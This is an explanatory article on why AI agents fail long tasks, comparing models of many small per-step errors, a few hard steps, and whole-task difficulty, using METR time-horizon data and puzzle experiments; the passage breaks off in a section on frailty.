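# Many Small Slips or a Few Hard Steps: Why AI Agents Fail Long Tasks

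## How long agent runs are modelled, and the question at issue

AI agents are language models that use tools over many turns to carry out tasks. They fail more often on longer tasks, but the reason is not obvious, because very different patterns of error can produce the same overall success rate.

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser and feeds the results back. A step is one turn, in which the model produces some reasoning and one action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the environment returns a result. A trajectory is the full ordered record of the steps in one run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls this a transcript or trace. A trajectory can have hundreds of steps, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). *DeFA*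 (2026), a paper on diagnosing failed runs, gives a small example of a failed run in which a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent used the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count was given as the answer at step 19.

The score at the end of a run is much cruder than the record. A grader, often a program, checks the result, and in the work most relevant here it returns only a pass or a fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, scored every run this way for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some of their tasks have a natural yes-or-no answer, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Others have a continuous score, such as how low an agent can push the error of a machine-learning model. For those they set a threshold at human performance and counted everything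 below it as failure, so most partial progress on the hardest tasks scored zero. A run that went wrong at its third command gets the same score as one that went wrong just before the finish. Graders can also misjudge a run. Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

METR uses one number, the time horizon, to summarise how an agent's success falls on longer tasks. It is the time humans take on tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of a suite of 170 tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length t, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. They then fitted a logistic curve to the passes and failures, P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how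 steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the horizon for any other success rate P is h × (1/P − 1)^(1/β), as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

The newest figures come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting from The Information.

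The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it involves a lot of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, is a long task. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in that logarithm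 elsewhere, so moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The product rule and hazard

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but contains no steps, so it cannot explain the fall. The simplest model that does contain steps treats a task as a chain in which any error is fatal. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of getting each step right:

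P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of getting that step right given that all the earlier ones went right, so the steps need not be independent. But the rule assumes that errors are fatal, and often they are not. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that a trajectory may contain several mistakes without ending in failure. Agents have also become better at noticing that something went wrong. Kwa and colleagues labelled a sample of failed runs by hand and attributed 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 agent to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1.

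The same formula can account for recovery if a step counts as failed only when an error made there is never repaired. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps but repairs 72% of those errors has an effective failure rate of 1.4% per step. However, p then depends not only on how often the agent gets a step right but also on whether it repairs its errors, which may happen many steps later.

Hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. Under the product rule, the hazard at a step is one minus that step's p. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, and it is useful here because it draws attention to where in a run failure is most likely. Hazard may be constant throughout a run, or near zero for long stretches with a few sharp peaks. It can also be measured per minute of human working time instead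 of per step. A hazard that is constant on one scale may vary on the other, since an agent may do an hour of human work in one command and spend forty steps on a detail that a person would settle at a glance.

### Two profiles with the same success rate

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 98.62%. Call this profile A. In profile B the task also has 50 steps, but the agent gets 47 of them right 99.95% of the time and the other three only 80% of the time. Both agents succeed in about half of their runs:

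A: 0.9862⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

B: 0.9995⁴⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.977 × 0.512 ≈ 0.50

The mean failure rate per step is also similar, at 1.38% in A and 1.25% in B. If the two tasks took a person equally long, they would appear at the same point on METR's chart. Their results would differ, however, if conditions changed.

| Change | Success in A | Success in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 50 more steps of the common kind | 25% | 49% |
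| Half the failure rate on the common steps | 71% | 51% |
| Half the failure rate on the three hard steps | (has none) | 71% |

In A every step is of the common kind, so doubling the length squares the success rate. In B the extra 50 steps barely lower the success rate, since together they go wrong only about 2.5% of the time. General improvements in reliability that don't extend to the three hard steps help A a great deal but B very little. Improving a single step can help B much more than A. Making one step of A infallible raises success from 50% to just under 51%, while doing the same for one of B's hard steps raises it to about 63%.

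The 49% in the table depends heavily on what the extra steps are. If doubling the task's length also adds three more steps at 80%, B drops to 25%, the same as A. Time-horizon data mostly show that agents do worse on longer tasks, which fits both profiles if hard steps appear at a steady rate as tasks grow. Telling the profiles apart requires lengthening a task with easy steps only, improving performance on some steps but not others, or examining the runs themselves.

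### Critical steps and decisive errors

Looking inside the runs invites a confusion between two things that people tend to call "the step that mattered".

A critical step is one that, judged before the run, accounts for a large share of the total chance of failure. Whether a step is critical depends on both the task and the agent, since a step that is hard for one model may not be hard for another. Taking logarithms of the product rule gives a sum, −ln P = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ, and a step's share is its term divided by that sum. In profile B, each hard step contributes about 32% of the sum and the three together about 97%, while each common step contributes less than 0.1%. In profile A, every step contributes 2%, so no step is critical.

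The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, so it can be identified only after the run ends. The definition comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built a collection of failed runs called Who&When and had three experts mark the decisive error in each. Formally, they keep all earlier steps, replace the wrong action with a right one, adjust the later actions so that they are correct too, and ask whether the run would then succeed. Assuming that the later actions are correct is a strong assumption. An agent with profile A that gets a second chance at step 10 still has 40 steps ahead and would finish only about 57% of the time, yet its error at step 10 counts as decisive because the definition assumes that the remaining steps go well. In the film-ranking run, the experts and the *DeFA* method both put the decisive error at step 16, where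 the agent compared the rankings, rather than at step 12, which supplied the table, or step 19, which reported the count.

If any error is fatal, every failed run has a decisive error under both profile A and profile B. The profiles differ in where these errors fall over many runs of the same task. In A, they are spread across all 50 steps, and no step accounts for more than about 3% of failures. In B, at least 95% of them fall on the same three steps, which can come anywhere in the task. One failed run therefore provides almost no evidence about which profile produced it.

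*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* starts from the premise that a single early decision in a long trajectory introduces the error that causes the task to fail. This premise does not by itself support profile B, because it could also hold for every failed run of an agent whose steps were all equally risky. Runs without a decisive error don't rule out profile B either. An agent with that profile gets past all three of its critical steps in 51% of runs, and most of those runs succeed and contain no decisive error.

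### Three views

Both profiles describe a single task on which every run has the same chance of success. An agent can also score 50% over many tasks by always solving half of them and never solving the rest. METR's data fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the remainder.

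That leaves three views of why agents fail long tasks. The first is that failure builds up from many small slips, meaning errors on steps that the agent usually gets right, so each added step slightly lowers the chance of success. Toby Ord gives the purest version of this view in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), where he argues that hazard is roughly constant per minute of human working time. The second view is that a few hard steps decide the outcome, and length matters mainly because longer tasks tend to contain more of them. The third is that difficulty belongs to the task as a whole, so some tasks are harder for an agent from beginning to end. Statisticians express this as frailty, an unobserved factor, the same for every run of a task, that multiplies the hazard.

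These explanations can all be true at once. Profile B already includes small slips, though they account for little of its failure. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have twice B's failure rate at every step and the other half have half B's rate. The agent then passes about 21% of its runs on the harder tasks and 72% on the easier ones, for an average of about 46%. Slips, hard steps and differences between whole tasks all contribute to that result. The dispute is over how much of the failure on real tasks each of them explains.

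## The view that failure builds up from many small slips

On this view, an agent runs a small risk of a fatal error at every step, and longer tasks fail more often only because they have more steps.

### A half-life for agents

In his 2025 essay, Ord uses data from Kwa and colleagues, in which success falls with task length roughly as if each agent had a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time. With a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of success on a task of length t is P(t) = e^(−λt), an exponential curve like that of radioactive decay. The agent's 50% time horizon h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life, and P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

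The exponential curve has one free parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord fitted exponential curves to the results of six agents and found that they matched the data better than METR's logistic curves for some agents, worse for others and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and needs one parameter, while the logistic needs two. He did not make a formal statistical comparison but recommended one.

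The trend over time also fits this view. In the 2025 data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ord points out that horizons at every success rate can grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor at every point, and he infers that agents have improved evenly. Because his reasoning holds whatever shape the hazard has, the trend is better evidence for even improvement than for a constant hazard.

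Ord proposes that a long task is a series of subtasks, and that failing any one of them ends the attempt. The subtasks can differ in size, because only the total time they would take a human matters. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is one 60-minute job, six 10-minute jobs, or a 20-minute job followed by forty 1-minute ones. This would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord takes the good fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, since otherwise a failed subtask would not end the attempt.

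People seem to follow a different curve. The human baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, an arithmetic error that makes the gap look much smaller than it is. People may be better at repairing failed subtasks, or the curve may only look flatter because it pools people of different ability.

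Ord always called the constant hazard a rough regularity, and has since abandoned it. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the hazard probably falls as a task proceeds. The hazard could still be constant within each task. Ord had noted that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to decline, because most successes at long lengths come from the safer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that every logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could come from averaging over tasks with constant hazards. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises, so a horizon curve alone can't show how the hazard changes within a task.

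### From step accuracy to run length

Counting steps instead of minutes makes the arithmetic plainer. If every step has the same accuracy p, the product rule becomes P = pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so the length at which success falls to s is

n = ln s / ln p

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula as an illustration, but in their experiments step accuracy fell as runs went on.

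| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, ln p is close to −ε and the 50% length is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving from 99% to 99.5% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. Repairing more errors has the same effect. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps and repairs 72% of those errors has a 50% length of 49 steps. If it repaired 86% of them, the length would be 99.

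In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) describe two software engineers who would judge the same progress differently. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each interval, so there is less left to gain as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants the longest task that an agent can finish at a tolerable error rate, and that length has no upper limit. The small gains in accuracy may require much more compute, though. Fogelson and colleagues apply the product rule to tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and estimate that halving the error rate by increasing training compute alone would take roughly 90 times as much.

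### A million steps without an error

Redundancy can also lower the error rate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per move would finish those 20 disks with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Earlier researchers had found that a leading model writing out the whole solution by itself usually managed five or six disks and almost never many more.

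Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The strategy determined every move, so the model did not have to plan. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and this position went into the next call.

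For each move they sampled answers until one led every rival by three votes. Suppose each sample is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong samples agree with one another. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model errs once in 1,000 samples, about the measured rate for short answers, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per move to about one in a billion. A run of a million moves then succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so very long runs need only slightly more samples per step than shorter ones.

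The formula assumes that errors on the same move are independent, but confused answers could violate that assumption. The error rate rose to around one in ten once answers passed about 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted and sampled a new one instead of trying to repair it. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

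Two features of the puzzle mattered a great deal. First, its moves are close to equally hard for the model. The error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, and when they tested 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times. Second, the moves are easy to check. Each has a single right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by exact match, and the researchers could measure the error rate against known answers before paying for the full run. Tasks such as writing a program or investigating a fault rarely have either feature.

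Even in this puzzle, one move, number 10,241, was much harder than the rest and took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers, the model misread the list of disks on one peg, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one, and put disk 13 on top of disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues saw no apparent reason for such exceptions, and they warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long run fail.

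Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. By the formula above, a step that the model gets right 40% of the time is right only 23% of the time after a vote with a lead of three. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem when they tried the one-move-per-call method on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves. But in puzzles of 168 moves or more, it got a few of the moves wrong over half the time, and adding votes did not help because the wrong answer still won the vote. The million-move run shows that slips can be made rare enough for very long tasks, as long as there is no step that the model usually gets wrong.

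### When unequal steps average out

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton objected to Ord that a longer task has more subtasks but is also more likely to contain an especially hard one. Ord agreed that subtasks differ in difficulty. He described the constant hazard as a first-order approximation and a null hypothesis to test other models against, and suggested a product of unequal probabilities as a more natural model. A constant hazard may still be good enough, because the differences should average out over many steps.

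If a task's success rate is P and each step's is p, the product rule means that −ln P is the sum of −ln p over all the steps. Success therefore depends only on the number of steps and the average of −ln p. Suppose a task draws its steps at random from a pool in which the agent gets half the steps right 99.5% of the time and the other half 98% of the time. Most 100-step tasks from this pool have a success rate between 26% and 31%, so the particular steps drawn hardly matter. The success rate of a 200-step task is about the square of that.

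In another pool, 99% of steps are easy, and the agent gets each one right 99.95% of the time. The other 1% are hard, and it gets each one right only 30% of the time. The average of −ln p is almost the same as before, but tasks of equal length no longer have similar chances of success. About 37% of 100-step tasks have no hard step, and the agent completes these 95% of the time. Another 37% have one hard step and succeed 29% of the time, while 18% have two and succeed 9% of the time. These differences would average out only in tasks of tens of thousands of steps, which the agent would practically never finish.

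So averaging works within a task if it has many steps and none of them dominates. At the 50% horizon the sum is ln 2, or 0.69. A step the agent gets right 99% of the time contributes only 0.01 to it, whereas each hard step in profile B contributes almost a third. If the agent cannot do a step at all, −ln p is infinite for that step, and no number of easy steps can compensate.

Success rates averaged over many tasks can fall exponentially whether failures come from small slips or rare hard steps, which weakens the evidence for small slips. If every step is drawn independently from the same pool, the mean success rate of n-step tasks is the pool's mean step success rate raised to the power n. In the pool with rare hard steps, that gives 47% at 100 steps and 22% at 200, so doubling the length squares the success rate even though the hard steps cause nearly all the failures. METR's curves are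 averages over tasks, so an exponential fit to them would be evidence that risk builds up steadily as tasks get longer, but it could not show whether that risk comes from many small slips or a few hard steps.

### What the view predicts

On this view, doubling a task's length by adding more steps of the same kind should square the success rate. An agent that starts at 80% should fall to 64% after one doubling, 41% after two, and 17% after three. An average over different tasks can show the same pattern for other reasons, so lengthening a single task is a better test.

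Repeated runs offer another way to check whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two independent one-hour runs carry the same total hazard as one two-hour run, so two-run success (the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed) on one-hour tasks should equal ordinary success on two-hour tasks. Zhao shows that this holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as runs are independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Using this result to describe what happens within a task also requires the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

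Fatal errors should also occur anywhere in a run. In profile A, the 50-step task on which every step is equally risky, 59% of failures fall in the first 25 steps and 41% in the last 25. The first half has more only because a run that has failed can't fail again.

Finally, if a second run of the same task fails, it should fail at a different step. An agent with profile A that fails at step 12 will get that step right more than 98% of the time when it next reaches it. Two failed runs would fail at the same step only about 2% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in profile B, where three hard steps cause nearly all the failures.

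## The view that a few hard steps decide the outcome

On this view, an agent has almost no risk of failing during most of a long task, and its failures happen at a few hard steps. Agents fail longer tasks more often because those tasks tend to contain more hard steps.

### Two kinds of step

The simplest model of this view sorts steps into two groups. Suppose a task has n steps, m of them hard. The agent gets each easy step right with probability a and each hard step right with probability b, so the product rule becomes

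P = a^(n − m) × b^m

This is a mixture model, meaning one in which steps come from groups with different failure probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each group:

−ln P = (n − m)(−ln a) + m(−ln b)

The hard steps' share of the failure is the second term divided by the total. In profile B, where 47 steps each succeed 99.95% of the time and three each succeed 80% of the time, that share is about 97%.

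A step that the agent gets right 80% of the time lowers its chance of finishing the task as much as 446 steps at 99.95%, and a step at 30% lowers it as much as about 2,400 such steps. But hard steps dominate only if the agent almost never fails the others. If it got B's easy steps right 99% of the time, the share of the three hard steps would drop to 59%. So failure should become more concentrated in the hard steps as agents get better at routine work, even if the hard steps stay just as hard.

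Retrying has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can tell when a step has gone wrong and can try it up to three times. If the tries are independent, a step with an 80% chance of success per try succeeds 99.2% of the time, but a step the agent cannot do still fails every time.

### Why average step accuracy misleads

The geometric mean of a set of numbers is never higher than their arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. The nth root of a task's success rate is the geometric mean of its step accuracies. If p̄ is their ordinary average, then

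P ≤ p̄ⁿ

For a fixed average accuracy, a task is easiest when all its steps are equally hard. Consider three 50-step tasks on which the agent's average step accuracy is 98%. If every step is at 98%, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. If 48 steps are certain and two are at 50%, it succeeds 25% of the time. If 49 steps are certain and one is impossible, it never succeeds.

Differences in step accuracy lower a task's success rate only slightly when they are mild. Profile B has a 50% success rate and an average step accuracy of 98.75%. If all 50 steps had that accuracy, the success rate would be 53%. Very hard steps can reduce the success rate to zero, so the average step accuracy sets only an upper limit on it.

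### The same success curve from different steps

If tasks draw their steps independently from one pool, this penalty doesn't appear in a plot of success against task length. For any mix of easy and hard steps in the pool, the average success rate of n-step tasks is μⁿ, where μ is the pool's average step accuracy.

Suppose an agent faces two pools of 34-step tasks. In the first, it has a 98% chance of getting each step right, so it completes each task with probability 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. In the second, each step has a 2% chance of being impossible for the agent, and it always gets the other steps right. About half of these tasks have no impossible step. The agent always completes those and always fails the rest, so its average success rate is also about 50%. With 68 steps per task, both averages fall to about 25%.

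Running each task twice can distinguish small, uniform error rates from a few impossible steps, even when single runs succeed 50% of the time in both cases. If every step has a 98% chance of success, both runs succeed 25% of the time. If some steps are impossible and the rest always succeed, the second run always ends like the first, so both succeed 50% of the time. If 4% of steps have a 50% chance of success and the rest always succeed, the two-run success rate falls between 25% and 50%.

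| Pool for the 34 steps | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Twenty runs all succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step at 98% | 50% | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 4% of steps at 50%, the rest certain | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| 2% of steps impossible, the rest certain | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This is consistent with the inequality, which compares tasks with the same average step accuracy. When each task's steps are chosen at random, some tasks get no hard steps, and the higher success rate on those tasks exactly offsets the lower rate on the others.

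Two-run success in this model is (μ² + σ²)ⁿ, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of step accuracy in the pool. The single-run average depends only on μ, so it can't be used to estimate σ². *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states more generally that if repeated runs share any hidden condition that affects their success, the chance that all k succeed is at least the single-run rate to the power k. The paper recommends the gap between these two probabilities as a quick check before treating repeated runs as independent trials.

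Repeated runs of METR's tasks agree more often than task length alone would predict. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with a predicted rate of about 60%. But this agreement doesn't prove that a few hard steps decide the outcome. The rate of success in both of two runs would also be 50% if the agent always completed half the tasks and found the other half too hard from beginning to end.

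Impossible steps can also be mistaken for a hazard that rises during a task. In Zhao's frailty model, the hazards of all tasks follow one common curve, scaled up or down for each task. Tasks that an agent always or never completes are the limiting case in which that curve rises ever more steeply. But in the pool with impossible steps, the next step is as likely to be impossible at the start of a task as at the end. Each task that has such a step has a spike in its hazard wherever that step falls.

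### Key tokens

Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply the two-group model to tokens. They were answering an argument that they trace to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of a fully correct output is (1 − e)ⁿ, which tends to zero as outputs get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues object that language models often write thousands of coherent tokens. They propose that only 5–10% of tokens are "key", in that getting them right depends on distant context or general knowledge, and that errors on the rest are rare or harmless. With k key tokens,

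P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If errors are concentrated in key tokens but these make up 7% of the output at every length, doubling the length doubles their number, and success still falls exponentially. The fall is slower only if key tokens become a smaller share of the output as it grows, and Arbuzov and colleagues consider three ways this could happen. The table compares these with proportional growth in key tokens, starting from 50% success at 1,000 tokens and ignoring errors on other tokens.

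| Number of key tokens grows with | Success at 2,000 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 25% | 0.1% |
| √n | 38% | 11% |
| ln n | 47% | 40% |
| Nothing (it is constant) | 50% | 50% |

The logistic curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is close to the √n row. With β = 1, success falls from 50% to 33% when the task length doubles, and to 9% when it grows tenfold. This is weak support at best, because the curve measures task length in human working time rather than tokens, and because averaging over easy and difficult tasks can produce a similar curve.

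Little of the theory rests on measured error rates. The 5–10% figure is supported by an experiment the paper cites, in which Fang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without distant context and found that about 9% of tokens depended on it. But a token can depend on distant context and still be easy to get right, and the paper reports no separate error rates for key and other tokens. The paper also assumes that k grows slowly, and defends this mainly by arguing that even a book draws on a limited set of important facts.

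Arbuzov and colleagues also cite voting as evidence. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. They see such gains as a challenge to the idea that errors accumulate independently, but small independent slips could produce them too. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the wrong answers are spread over many values, the most common answer will almost always be right, wherever the errors occurred in each attempt.

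Voting fails when most attempts make the same mistake at the same place, as they would at a very hard step. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest, however, that different attempts tend to err at different decision points, which brings their theory closer to the small-slips view than it first appears. If an answer has 70 key tokens and a 1% error rate on each, it succeeds about 50% of the time, and each key token accounts for only 1.4% of the total chance of failure. No single token is critical, so the answer behaves like profile A with 70 steps.

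The sequel, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the view that a few hard steps decide the outcome. It divides key tokens into easy and hard ones and attributes most failures to the hard ones. It acknowledges that existing data do not show what fraction of key tokens are hard, because error catalogues record what kind of error occurred but not how often each kind of decision goes wrong.

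Arbuzov and colleagues do show that the same kinds of error recur. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, two error types made up 86% of failures across 14 models. But one of the two was AssertionError, which Python raises when a test finds a wrong result, so it covers most of the ways a program can run and still be wrong. Errors of the same type also need not occur in the same place. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that reliability remains difficult when the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task, and this may well be true of long agent tasks.

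In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Kang and Lee (2026) look for still smaller triggers of failure, single tokens that make a model fail a maths problem that it solves in other attempts.

### Subtasks out of reach

In a simpler version of this view, tasks are made up of subtasks from a large pool, and an agent either can or can't do each one, rather than having some risk of failing at it. The 2% in the 34-step example is then the share of the pool that the agent can't do, and the hazard measures missing skills.

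If an agent's failure rate per subtask halves, the slips view implies that the agent has become twice as careful. On the hard-steps view, it has instead learned to do half of the things it previously could not do. If those skills depend mainly on having seen similar subtasks in training, longer horizons in software would give little reason to expect longer horizons in fields where training examples are scarce.

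The main question is whether the same subtasks fail in every run. An average failure rate of 2% could mean that the agent fails the same 2% of subtasks every time, or that it has a one-in-fifty chance of failing any given subtask.

The all-or-nothing version of this view can't fully explain why agents fail. If every subtask were either certain or impossible, every run of a task would end the same way, yet METR's GPT-5 agent had mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. The agent must therefore succeed at some subtasks only some of the time. Retries also make the distinction between certain and impossible subtasks less sharp, because an agent that fails a subtask on its first attempt may be nearly certain to complete it later if the environment shows what went wrong.

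### Why length still predicts failure

Ord treats an hour of work as equally risky however it divides into subtasks. Under the mixture model, the risk depends heavily on how many hard steps the hour contains. In the earlier pool, 99% of steps have a 99.95% chance of success and 1% have a 30% chance. An agent drawing on that pool completes a 200-step task with no hard steps 90% of the time, but completes a 20-step task with two hard steps only 9% of the time.

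Length still predicts failure across many tasks, because a longer task has more chances to include a hard step. In this pool, 82% of 20-step tasks have no hard step, compared with 13% of 200-step tasks. Among tasks with the same number of hard steps, length would make little difference, but someone who could see only the lengths might mistake length for the cause of failure.

A task's length may also be only weakly related to the number of hard steps an agent must complete. A long task may repeat one kind of work many times and so contain few distinct challenges, or it may offer several routes to the goal, some of which avoid the hard step. Some difficulties, such as working out what ambiguous instructions mean, come up once however long the task is.

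Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. This may be because tasks in that range have about the same number of hard steps, but other explanations are possible, since they estimated the difficulty of whole tasks and not of steps.

### Predictions, and a puzzle that fits them

Observing a mixture of easy and hard steps requires measuring the error rate at each step. Pushkin and Abbé did this for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. They sampled 50 answers for every move, giving the model the correct position each time so that earlier errors could not affect the result. In the larger puzzles, both GPT-5.2 and o4-mini had error rates above 50% on a few moves, among many easy ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8% on any move.

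If a few hard steps decide the outcome, failed runs of the same task should keep ending at the same steps. If one step were impossible and the rest were easy, nearly all failed runs would end at the impossible one. The errors in Checkers Jumping repeated in this way and had a recognisable cause. When a red piece joined a long row of other red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out of the new position. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. In 100 samples of one of its hardest moves in the 195-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 gave only two different answers, one 78 times and the other 22 times.

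The comparison has to be between runs of the same agent, because the hard moves differed considerably between models, by much more than sampling noise could explain. Pooling several agents' failures could therefore make the failures look scattered even if each agent always failed in the same place.

Adding easy steps should reduce success only modestly. An agent with profile B that faces 500 more steps at 99.95% would still succeed 39% of the time, down from 50%. With profile A, 500 more of its usual steps would cut success to 0.05%. The million-move run by Meyerson and colleagues shows how long a series of easy steps can be, but each call in that run left out the earlier history. The prediction applies only if the added steps stay easy in the longer task and do not change the difficulty of the others, and either condition may fail for an agent that keeps its full history.

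Fixing one kind of step should raise success sharply. If all three hard steps in profile B always succeeded, the overall success rate would rise from 50% to 98%, and a single fix might be enough if the three fail for the same reason. Pushkin and Abbé suggest labelling each piece in Checkers Jumping so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical symbols, but they did not test this.

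A more general remedy, a system called LEAD, first sampled several answers for a move and accepted the answer if they all agreed. If they disagreed, LEAD had the model predict eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before, and took a vote among the resulting answers for the disputed move. Predicting ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones. With voting on isolated moves, o4-mini solved 16% of the 168-move puzzles and none of the 195-move puzzles. With LEAD, it solved 56% and 76%, respectively. LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens on the longer puzzle, but using those tokens for more votes on isolated moves would probably not have matched its results.

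A move's difficulty also depended on how the model reached it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 255-move puzzle right only half the time when it started from the position just before that move, but in every sample when it started two or three moves earlier and worked forward. A step can therefore be critical in one run and easy in another, which makes hard steps more difficult to recognise in agents that choose their own path through a task.

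## The view that difficulty belongs to the task as a whole

An agent may finish one task in nearly every run and another almost never, even if both take a person an hour. If the second task is riskier at every step, the outcome of a run depends mainly on the task and much less on luck during the run. Tasks of this kind also distort the link between length and failure, and demographers found the same distortion in death rates decades ago.

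### Frailty

Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations in which some people are inherently frailer than others. Standard tables don't account for these differences. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors at each age are hardier than the original group. The population's death rate therefore rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk of death, and standard tables underestimate how fast individuals age.

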